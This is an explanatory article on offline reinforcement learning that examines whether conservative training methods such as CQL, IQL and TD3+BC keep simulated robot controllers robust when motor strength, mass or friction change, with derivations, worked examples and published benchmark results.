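# Does pessimism make offline-trained policies more or less robust to changed physics?

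## What do offline learners avoid, and what counts as changed physics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a walking robot, from numerical rewards. In the usual online form, the program acts, observes the result, adjusts and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns a controller from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, with no further interaction during training. This is useful because trial and error on a real robot, vehicle or patient is expensive and can cause harm, while logs of past operation often already exist.

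A program that learns from a fixed record tends to overrate actions the record does not contain. The standard algorithms therefore use pessimism, also called conservatism, which is a training rule that lowers the estimated value of poorly supported actions or keeps the controller near the recorded ones. A deployed robot also faces changes in physics, such as weakened motors, a different load, a floor slicker than the laboratory's, or a bump from a person. Whether pessimism helps or hurts under these changes depends on what the algorithms restrict, which physical change a test applies, and how the tester scores the result.

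### States, actions and returns

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes such a problem in the usual way, as a Markov decision process. A state $s$ describes the system at one moment; for a simulated robot it lists positions, joint angles and velocities. An action $a$ is the command for that moment, typically one number per motor. The transition dynamics $T(s'|s,a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For a robot, these dynamics capture the physics, including gravity, masses, friction and motor strength. A reward $r$ scores each step, for instance by forward speed. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and during training a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 gives later rewards less weight.

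Most of the algorithms below learn a Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursive relation, the Bellman equation, written here for a policy that gives one definite action per state:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot|s,a)}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. An algorithm can therefore learn from single recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. It adds the recorded reward to the discounted current estimate for the next state, then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the sum. Many algorithms use two neural networks, a critic that estimates $Q$ and an actor that is the policy. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated values.

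In the offline setting, all transitions come from a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The policy or mixture of policies that collected it is the behavior policy, $\pi_b$. The physics during collection are the nominal dynamics. Every next state $s'$ in the dataset is a sample from those dynamics, so a learner with no other source of knowledge has no evidence about any other physics.

### How unseen actions come to look good

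The problem arises in the term $Q(s',\pi(s'))$. The dataset contains the state $s'$ but may not contain the action $\pi(s')$, because the current policy differs from the one that collected the data. When the action is missing, the critic estimates its value by extrapolating from actions that are in the dataset.

Suppose that in some state the recorded commands to a knee motor lie between 0.1 and 0.3, stronger commands in this range did slightly better, and the best of them has a true value of 50. The value network extrapolates this trend and assigns 80 to a command of 1.0, which would actually make the robot fall forward and is worth 5. The actor is trained to choose commands with high estimated values, so it moves to 1.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learning target for the preceding state now includes 79.2 instead of the 49.5 that the best recorded command would have contributed. Further updates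 spread the overestimate to earlier states.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that even unbiased extrapolation errors lead to persistent overestimation, because maximisation picks out the ones that happen to be positive. In online learning, the policy tries the overrated action, the robot falls, and the fall enters the data, which corrects the error. An offline learner collects no new data, so the error goes uncorrected.

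Fujimoto, Meger and Precup showed this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a common actor-critic algorithm. They trained agents offline on three kinds of data: a million steps from a training run with heavy random exploration, the experience another DDPG agent was collecting as it learned, and a million steps from a fully trained expert. In every case, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, even when both learned from the same experience. With expert data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

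*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) traces the instability of offline Q-learning to targets that rely on actions outside the data, and shows how the error accumulates through repeated Bellman updates. In experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the return of an unmodified online algorithm first rose and then fell sharply as offline training continued. Larger datasets of the same kind generally did not prevent the fall.

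Levine and colleagues note that training evaluates the critic only at states from the dataset, so the mismatch during training is only in the actions. The standard remedies address this mismatch. Unfamiliar states become a problem only when the finished policy runs.

### Where caution enters the training objectives

Behavior cloning (BC) is the simplest way to learn from recordings, and it ignores rewards altogether. It treats control as ordinary supervised learning and fits the policy to the recorded actions. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives the plainest version:

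$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is an average over state-action pairs in the dataset, and the bracketed term is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. BC has no critic, so it cannot overestimate action values. It also cannot distinguish good recorded behavior from bad, so the quality of the learned policy depends heavily on the behavior that produced the data.

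TD3+BC joins this cloning term to a standard online algorithm, TD3. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the objective of the actor to

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)| \text{ over the data}}$$

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises the policy for departing from the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the two terms comparable whatever the scale of the rewards. If commands run from −1 to 1, the cloning penalty is at most 4 per motor, while the size of the value term averages about $c$ when the policy stays near the data. Fujimoto and Gu used $c = 2.5$. Performance hardly differed between 2 and 3, but it began to fall on some tasks at 1, where imitation dominates, and at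 4, where value dominates. They also rescaled each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic keeps its usual training rule, so only the actor's training makes the method cautious, because a policy that stays close to recorded actions seldom requires the critic to evaluate others.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works on the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual error in the Bellman equation. In the basic form, which *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses to introduce the method, the loss is

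$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $y$ is the Bellman target, the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, and $\alpha \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracket after $\alpha$ lowers the values of actions that the current policy favors and raises the values of actions in the data. If the network could set every value freely, the minimum would lie at

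$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose a state has two possible actions, one making up 90 per cent of the recordings and the other 10 per cent, and the policy picks each half the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction raises the common action's estimated value by 0.44 and lowers the rare one's by 4. Its size depends on how often the policy picks an action relative to how often that action was recorded. A widely used variant replaces the average over the policy's actions with a soft maximum over all actions, which lowers whichever values are currently highest. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with $\alpha$ large enough, the estimated value of the policy at recorded states is, with high probability, no higher than its true value.

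Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the doubtful query altogether. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, learn a second function, $V(s)$, which estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are. They fit it by expectile regression, a lopsided form of least squares:

$$\min_V\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L_\tau(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big], \qquad L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases}\tau\,u^2 & u \ge 0\\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & u<0\end{cases}$$

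With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary averaging. Larger values of $\tau$ give more weight to actions worth more than the current estimate, which raises $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action. If a state has two equally common recorded actions worth 0 and 10, the fitted value is $10\tau$, which is 5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a balance between exploiting the best observed actions and resisting noise in a finite sample.

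The Q-function then learns from $V$ by plain least squares:

$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

No policy appears in either formula, and the critic never has to value an action outside the dataset. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine keep $V$ and $Q$ apart for a reason that bears on physics. A single lopsided fit to the targets would also favor transitions in which the environment happened to be kind, and would mistake luck for a good action. The plain average in the second formula removes that optimism about random outcomes. A last step extracts the policy:

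$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log\pi(a|s)\big]$$

This is weighted behavior cloning, in which recorded actions get more weight if their value exceeds the state's value. At $\beta = 0$ all weights are equal, so the rule reduces to plain cloning. A large $\beta$ concentrates the policy on the best recorded actions.

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL build in caution at different points in the algorithm, but all three restrict actions at recorded states. TD3+BC's cloning penalty compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones at states in $\mathcal{D}$. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues deliberately confine the CQL penalty to states in the dataset. IQL evaluates only recorded state-action pairs. None of the formulas includes a second set of dynamics, a range of motor strengths or any other term for changed physics, and the "true value" in the CQL guarantee is the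 return under the dynamics that produced the data. An action that works well at nominal motor strength but fails at 80 per cent receives no penalty if it appears often in the dataset.

Staying near the recorded actions indirectly affects where the robot goes. Levine and colleagues cite a bound by which a policy that differs little from the behavior policy also visits similar states, though they call the bound very loose in practice. The bound compares two policies under the same dynamics. With weakened motors, even the behavior policy would visit different states, possibly out-of-distribution (OOD) ones that the dataset barely contains. The objectives don't specify what the policy network should output in such states.

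### The recorded data

Most experiments on this subject use data from D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a public collection built so that researchers could compare offline algorithms on the same data. Its locomotion tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the goal is to make a simple robot move forward as fast as it can. The robots include Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and, in later work, the four-legged Ant.

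Each robot comes with several grades of data. Fu, Nachum and colleagues made the medium grade by training a policy online with soft actor-critic (SAC), stopping early, and recording a million steps of the resulting policy. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this policy reaches about a third of expert performance. The expert grade holds a million steps from a policy that SAC trained to completion. Medium-expert combines the two datasets, for two million steps. Medium-replay holds everything the agent experienced while training to the medium level, including its early failures.

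Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so an expert dataset of a million steps can amount to little more than a thousand runs of the same practised gait. The grades differ simultaneously in quality and in coverage, which is the share of possible states and actions that the data contains. All grades for a given robot share the same physics because they come from one fixed set of simulator constants.

To compare tasks, Fu, Nachum and colleagues use a normalised score:

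$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{return of random actions}}{\text{expert return} - \text{return of random actions}}$$

Random behavior scores 0 and the expert 100.

### What a test can change

Perturbed dynamics are test-time physics that differ from the nominal physics. The most direct way to produce them is to edit the simulator's constants before an episode without changing the policy. A torso with 20 per cent more mass accelerates about 17 per cent less under the same force. Changing gravity changes the robot's weight and therefore the timing of its footfalls. Joint stiffness acts as a spring that pulls a limb back to its rest angle, so a stiffer joint resists the same command more strongly. Friction has a less smooth effect because it caps the horizontal force a foot can exert. Lowering the coefficient may change nothing until a stride needs more grip than the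 floor provides, and then the foot slips.

A tester can also leave the simulator alone and alter the command on its way from the policy to the motor. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, do this by scaling. For each motor $i$ they replace the command $a_i$ with

$$a_i' = (1+d_i)\,a_i$$

and hold the numbers $d_i$ fixed for the whole episode. They describe this as an attack on the action, but it is equally a change in the machine. Suppose motor $i$ turns a command into a torque of $k_i a_i$, where $k_i$ is its strength. After scaling, the torque is

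$$k_i\,a_i' = k_i(1+d_i)\,a_i$$

which is what a motor of strength $k_i(1+d_i)$ would deliver for the original command. The robot's next state depends on the torque, so the policy faces new dynamics $T'(s'|s,a) = T(s'|s,(1+d)a)$, with the scaling applied motor by motor. No sequence of states and commands could tell the two descriptions apart. A value of $d_i = -0.3$ is a motor at 70 per cent of its strength, and different values on different legs produce a limp.

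The equivalence has two small exceptions. First, simulators usually cap commands, say at 1, so scaling a command of 0.9 up by 30 per cent yields 1 instead of 1.17, and the "stronger" motor keeps its old maximum torque. Second, the rewards in these tasks subtract an effort penalty proportional to the squared command. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues compute this penalty from the scaled command, so a motor at 70 per cent strength incurs about half of it. On HalfCheetah, which has six motors, the unscaled penalty can total at most 600 over 1,000 steps, while offline returns are roughly 5,000 to 12,000.

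How the tester picks $d$ matters more. In the random condition, Ayabe and colleagues draw each $d_i$ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from −0.5 to 0.5 in most Ant experiments. In the adversarial condition, they use differential evolution to search for the most damaging $d$ within the same limits. The search starts with a population of candidates and builds new ones by adding scaled differences between existing candidates to the best found so far. A new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the policy's average return at least as much. After 30 generations, the result is a set of motor strengths that, as in the random condition, stays constant. The search runs separately against each trained policy, so two policies in the adversarial column may have faced different physics.

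Noise that is redrawn at every step makes the dynamics more random rather than altering the machine in a fixed way. Successive errors partly cancel, so a policy that copes well with jitter may still fail on a motor that is steadily weak. Lag, the delay between a command and the torque, departs further from the standard model because the next state depends on earlier commands that the state does not include.

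A push is a brief outside force. The physics are unchanged before and after it, and its lasting effect is to put the robot in a state it would not have reached on its own. Pushes therefore test what the policy does in unfamiliar states, whereas a changed mass or motor strength acts at every step, including in familiar states.

"Robustness" often also refers to handling sensor noise or corrupted training data. Sensor noise corrupts the policy's observations without changing how the body moves, and corrupted training data affects learning rather than deployment. Good results on either problem don't directly imply robustness to changed dynamics.

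### Three ways to score the damage

Absolute perturbed return is the return under the changed physics. Retained return divides it by the same policy's return under nominal dynamics, so 1 means no loss. The worst case over a range is the lowest return across all the physical settings tested. Robust Markov decision processes use the same criterion, with a set of possible dynamics in place of the single $T$. The invented returns below are for two policies as motor strength decreases.

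| Motor strength | Return of policy A | Return of policy B | Retained, A | Retained, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 85% | 8,000 | 4,800 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 6,000 | 4,500 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 55% | 1,500 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

At 70 per cent strength, policy A still runs faster and scores higher than B, but it has lost 40 per cent of its return while B has lost 10. Over the whole range, B has the better worst case, 4,000 to A's 1,500. If the tester had stopped at 70 per cent, A would have had the better worst case, 6,000 to B's 4,500. The range tested can therefore change which policy counts as more robust, just as the choice of measure can.

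Published results show the same conflict. Ayabe and colleagues trained TD3+BC on expert HalfCheetah data and compared it with PPO, a widely used online algorithm. Under random motor scaling, TD3+BC averaged a return of 9,034 and PPO 6,579. Without the scaling, their returns were 11,713 and 6,822, so TD3+BC kept 77 per cent of its performance and PPO 96 per cent. An operator who needs speed on a slightly worn robot would choose TD3+BC. However, PPO's smaller relative loss suggests that it produces less fragile behavior, although a slow gait also has less performance to lose.

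Retained return is meaningless when returns go negative, as they do for some policies on Ant. It also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If a policy's return falls from 5,000 to 3,000 and random actions earn 1,000, the ratio of raw returns is 0.60, but the ratio of normalised scores, which set random actions to zero, is 0.50. Ratios from different robots, or from papers with different conventions, are therefore not directly comparable.

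Averages also don't show how much a policy varies from one episode to the next. Under nominal physics, Fujimoto and Gu compared the worst of ten evaluation episodes with the mean and found large gaps for every offline algorithm they examined, but little spread for TD3 trained online. In the HalfCheetah comparison, the standard deviation under random scaling was 2,337 for TD3+BC and 161 for PPO. Some of that spread reflects the different motor strengths drawn in each episode, but TD3+BC already varied more with unchanged physics, with a standard deviation of 421 against 32 for PPO.

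## Does avoiding unfamiliar actions guard against unfamiliar dynamics in theory?

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC guard against actions with too few recorded examples. This gives no general protection against changed dynamics, though it can help in some cases. Some related forms of regularization have proofs of robustness, but most of the proofs concern changed rewards.

### Pessimism about data and pessimism about dynamics

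Pessimism about the data lowers an action's estimated value when the dataset contains few examples of it. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) describes how this reduces the coverage that offline theory requires. Classical results needed a dataset that covered nearly all states and actions, because the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data. With pessimism, partial coverage is enough, meaning roughly that the data must include the states and actions a good policy would visit.

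Pessimism about the dynamics lowers the value of an action if it would turn out badly under some physics in a chosen set, such as all motor strengths between 70 and 100 per cent. This reduction doesn't depend on the number of recordings.

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate problems that need separate remedies. Their method looks for the policy that solves

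$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})}\;\min_{P'\in\,\mathcal{U}(P)} J_{P'}(\pi)$$

where $J_{P'}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ under dynamics $P'$. The set $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ holds the models that the data have not ruled out, and $\mathcal{U}(P)$ holds the perturbed versions of a model $P$. As good data accumulate, $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{D})$ shrinks towards the nominal dynamics, but $\mathcal{U}(P)$ stays the same size, because a million more steps with healthy motors don't make a motor failure less likely.

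*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) makes the same point about the penalty. The penalty derived in standard offline theory accounts only for the mismatch with the behavior policy, so it no longer applies once the dynamics can shift. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* that earlier offline work, including the CQL paper, assumes the same dynamics in training and testing.

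Readers can't tell from a worst-case formula alone which kind of pessimism an algorithm applies. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains a policy against the worst transition model in a set of plausible ones. If "plausible" means consistent with the data, the set shrinks as the data grow. Training then protects the policy against errors in the learned model, but not against a motor that weakens later.

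### What CQL's lower bound guarantees

The lower bound that Kumar and colleagues prove for CQL's value estimate contains two correction terms:

$$\hat V(s)\;\le\;V_T^\pi(s)\;-\;\alpha\,(\text{accumulated penalty})\;+\;(\text{accumulated sampling error})$$

The sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recordings. Both the error and the penalty accumulate along the path the policy would take under the nominal dynamics $T$, and $\alpha$ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh the error.

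CQL's lower bound holds for the policy's average over actions, so the estimate for a single common action can still be too high. The bound also applies only to the dynamics under which the data were collected. Suppose CQL estimates a policy's value at 40 when its true value is 50. If the robot's motors drop to 70 per cent strength and the true value falls to 25, the estimate becomes far too optimistic without contradicting the theorem.

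Kumar and colleagues also show that, in the limit of infinite data, an extremely small $\alpha$ is enough for a lower bound. This makes sense for sampling error, which more data removes. But a penalty sized for sampling error would disappear as the dataset grew, even though uncertainty about future physics would remain.

A further theorem compares the learned policy with the behavior policy. In idealized form, CQL maximizes

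$$J_{\hat M}(\pi)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big)\Big]$$

where $\hat M$ is the decision process implied by the recorded transitions, and the average runs over the states the policy visits there. Kumar and colleagues deduce that the result is, with high probability, at most a small margin worse than the behavior policy, and better if the data are plentiful enough. Both returns in that comparison again come from the nominal dynamics. After a change in physics, the learned policy could do worse than the behavior policy it improved on.

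### How changed dynamics change the return

The effect of new physics on a fixed policy has an exact formula. Let $T$ be the nominal dynamics and $T'$ the perturbed ones, and let $V$ and $V'$ be the values of the same policy $\pi$ under each. The rewards for a given state and action stay the same. Under $T'$, the Bellman equation is

$$V'(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T'}V'(s')\big]$$

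and the equation for $V$ has $T$ and $V$ in the corresponding places. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward:

$$V'(s)-V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T'}V'(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')\big]$$

Now add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V'(s')$ inside the bracket. The difference splits into an immediate part and a future part:

$$V'(s)-V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[g(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim T}\big[V'(s')-V(s')\big]$$

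$$g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T'(\cdot|s,a)}V'(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot|s,a)}V'(s')$$

The last term of the first line is the same difference one step later, at a state reached under the nominal dynamics. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives a discounted sum of $g$ along a nominal trajectory. Let $d_T^\pi$ be the distribution of state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits under $T$, with later steps discounted and the weights scaled to add up to 1. Then

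$$J_{T'}(\pi)-J_T(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_T^\pi}\big[g(s,a)\big]$$

*Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) states this identity as a version of the simulation lemma, a standard tool for comparing a model with the process it imitates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the value difference by the same unrolling. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) treats the more general case in which the rewards also differ, which adds a term equal to the average change in reward divided by $1-\gamma$. This term matters for tests that compute a robot's effort penalty from the scaled command.

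As a small example, a robot earns a reward of 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall, with $\gamma=0.99$. Under nominal physics it falls with probability 0.001 per step, so its value when upright is $1/(1-0.99\times0.999)\approx 91.0$. On a slick floor the probability is 0.01 and the value is about 50.3. Only the upright state contributes to the identity. In that state $g=(0.990-0.999)\times50.3\approx-0.452$, and the policy spends 0.910 of its discounted time there under nominal physics. Multiplying the product of these by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)=99$ gives a loss of 40.7, which matches the difference between the two values. Raising the chance of falling by 0.9 percentage points cuts the return by 45 per cent because the robot runs that risk at every step.

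The term $g(s,a)$ is close to zero if the new physics barely change the next state, or if the change barely lowers the policy's return. A policy that walks slowly with a wide stance may recover from a slip that would make a sprinting policy fall. The values in $g$ are for the same policy under the new dynamics, so they already include how well that policy copes after a slip.

A cruder bound looks only at how far apart the two sets of dynamics are. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives it for rewards between 0 and 1:

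$$|J_{T'}(\pi)-J_T(\pi)|\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}(T',T)\big]$$

The average runs over the state-action pairs that the policy visits. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. With $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 19,800, while no policy's return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the average distance exceeds about 0.005. It is useless for the D4RL robots because MuJoCo computes the next state deterministically. Even a 1 per cent change in torque that moves the robot slightly produces two distributions with no overlap, and their distance is 1, the maximum. The important quantity for a robot is how much return it loses because of the displacement, which is measured by $g$ but not by total variation.

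Since the offline penalties contain no term for $T'$, pessimism can reduce the loss only by changing which state-action pairs the policy visits. It helps if $g$ is small for the pairs that the data covers well. Even then, the reduction in loss has to make up for any nominal return the learner gave up by being cautious.

### When avoiding a rare action helps

Suppose a learner must make a single choice between two actions. The dataset contains 1,000 samples of action A, with an estimated value of 8, and 10 samples of action B, with an estimated value of 10. A typical penalty for uncertainty is a constant divided by the square root of the count, because the error of an average shrinks at that rate. With a constant of 8, the scores are

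$$\text{A: } 8-\frac{8}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 7.75\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 10-\frac{8}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 7.47$$

The pessimistic learner takes A, and a learner without the penalty takes B. Assume both estimates are correct, so sampling error no longer matters. The table adds invented values under two different changes in physics.

| Action | Who takes it | Nominal value | Value if the change harms B | Value if the change harms A |
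|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pessimistic learner | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| B | Unpenalized learner | 10 | 3 | 9 |

If B is the fragile action, pessimism helps. The cautious learner's return is 2 points lower than the other learner's under nominal physics but 4 points higher under the new physics, and it keeps 88 per cent of its return while the other keeps 30 per cent. If A is the fragile action, the cautious learner gets 3 under the new physics and the other gets 9, so they keep 38 and 90 per cent of their returns respectively. The data, penalty and scores are identical in both cases, and changing the constant in the penalty would not help a learner work out which case it is in.

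The decision also depends on the number of samples, which has no bearing on physics. With 13 samples of B instead of 10, B's score rises to 7.78 and the pessimistic learner switches to B, even though B is as fragile as before.

Either case could arise on a real robot. B might be a lunge that the behavior policy seldom tried because it often ended in a fall, and such a lunge may well leave little margin for weaker motors. But if the data come from an expert whose one fast gait needs full torque, the common action is the fragile one, and the data may contain very few examples of a slower gait that would still work with a weak knee.

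Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue from cases like this that if a policy will keep learning or adapting in use, offline training should preserve uncertain actions instead of nearly ruling them out. In the case where A is fragile, a policy with a memory of recent outcomes could try A, get 3 instead of 8, and switch to B. A policy that almost never chooses B will be slow to discover that B is better. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, since removing it brings back the overestimated values it was meant to prevent. Preserving uncertain actions also helps little if a single bad action breaks the robot.

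### Training against the worst dynamics

Panaganti and colleagues put the possible changes in physics into the learning rule itself. For each state and action, they define a set of next-state distributions near the nominal one:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\Big\{P_{s,a}:\;\tfrac12\,\|P_{s,a}-T(\cdot|s,a)\|_1\le\rho\Big\}$$

The expression on the left of the inequality is the total variation distance, and the radius $\rho$ sets how much change the policy should withstand. The robust Bellman operator then replaces the ordinary expected next value with the lowest one in the set:

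$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P_{s,a}\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{s,a}}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

An offline learner can't evaluate this directly, because its data come only from $T$. Panaganti and colleagues get around the problem with an equivalent dual form. Writing $V(s)=\max_b Q(s,b)$ and $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0, it is

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)-\gamma\min_{\eta}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]-\eta+\rho\,\big(\eta-\min_{s''}V(s'')\big)_+\Big\}$$

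with $\eta$ between 0 and $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$. The search over distributions has become a search over one number, and the only expectation left is under the nominal dynamics.

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 2 with probability 0.1. The worst state anywhere is worth 0, and $\rho=0.2$. The ordinary expected value is 9.2. The worst distribution in the set moves 0.2 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst state, which gives $0.7\times10+0.1\times2=7.2$. In the dual form, the minimum lies at $\eta=10$, where the expression in braces equals $0.8-10+2=-7.2$. Negating this gives 7.2 again.

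This robust operator and CQL's penalty address different risks. CQL estimates an action's value conservatively under the nominal dynamics when data are scarce, and its pessimism about the action fades as data accumulate. The robust operator computes the action's worst-case value if the dynamics shift by up to $\rho$, so the value in the example is still 7.2 with infinite data. It also doesn't penalize rare actions, so an estimate of 10 from ten samples remains as unreliable as before. Protecting an offline learner against both risks requires both forms of pessimism, which is why Blanchet and colleagues combine them.

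Robustness also requires a broader dataset. Blanchet and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the data cover the states and actions the best robust policy would reach under both the nominal and the perturbed dynamics. Data from a robot walking with one practised gait on healthy motors may not include the stumbles that weak motors would cause.

The choice of set matters as much as the operator. If the nominal dynamics are deterministic, any weaker motor that sends the robot to a different next state lies at distance 1, so a set with $\rho=0.2$ doesn't contain it. The set contains models in which the robot usually moves as before but, with probability up to 0.2, jumps somewhere else. If the worst state is worth 0, the operator reduces to

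$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_b Q(s',b)$$

which is ordinary learning with a shorter horizon. The worst case may also differ from one state-action pair to the next, whereas a worn motor is weak everywhere. Training against such jumps may still help on a worn robot, and Panaganti and colleagues tested their algorithm in altered simulators, but the total-variation guarantee doesn't establish it.

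### Regularization and changed rewards

There is a serious case that staying near a reference policy provides robustness. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that penalizing a policy is equivalent to evaluating it under the worst-case reward, when the dynamics are fixed and the reward can vary within a set. The policy's worst-case value equals its value under the original reward minus a penalty determined by the set's shape.

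Derman and colleagues' examples include the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy departs from a given action distribution. That distribution can be the behavior policy, provided it gives every action some probability, so the equivalence covers a penalty for departing from the behavior policy. However, they state that policy regularization accounts only for uncertain rewards, not for uncertain dynamics.

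Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the worst-case rewards in more detail. With a KL penalty of weight $w$ toward $\pi_b$, the most damaging change lowers the reward of each action by

$$w\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}$$

If the policy picks an action 80 per cent of the time and the behavior policy picked it 20 per cent of the time, the reduction is $1.39w$. Rewards increase for actions that the policy picks less often than the behavior policy did. Under every permitted reward change, the policy's return is at least its penalized return under the original reward. The proof also covers a wider family of divergences. One of them is half of the CQL penalty term shown earlier, so the idealized form of CQL also guards against changed rewards.

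Could this protection extend to changed physics? The return-difference identity gives a way to check. For a fixed policy, replacing $T$ by $T'$ has the same effect on the return as keeping $T$ and adding $\gamma g(s,a)$ to the reward. The reward guarantee therefore applies if the equivalent loss, $\Delta(s,a)=-\gamma g(s,a)$, belongs to the permitted set. For the KL penalty, that means

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[e^{\Delta(s,a)/w}\big]\le 1$$

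on average over the states the policy visits. Suppose $w=1$ and the behavior policy chose two actions equally often. A change that costs one action 0.4 and benefits the other by 0.7 gives an average of 0.99, which qualifies. If both actions lose 0.4, the average is 1.49 and the guarantee doesn't apply.

The guarantee covers only changes that make some recorded actions worse and others better. A weakened motor that makes all the recorded actions worse is therefore outside the set, however large the penalty's weight. A perfect clone of the behavior policy incurs no penalty, so if the guarantee covered weak motors, it would imply that the clone performs just as well when the motors weaken, which is false.

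### What robustness to dynamics requires

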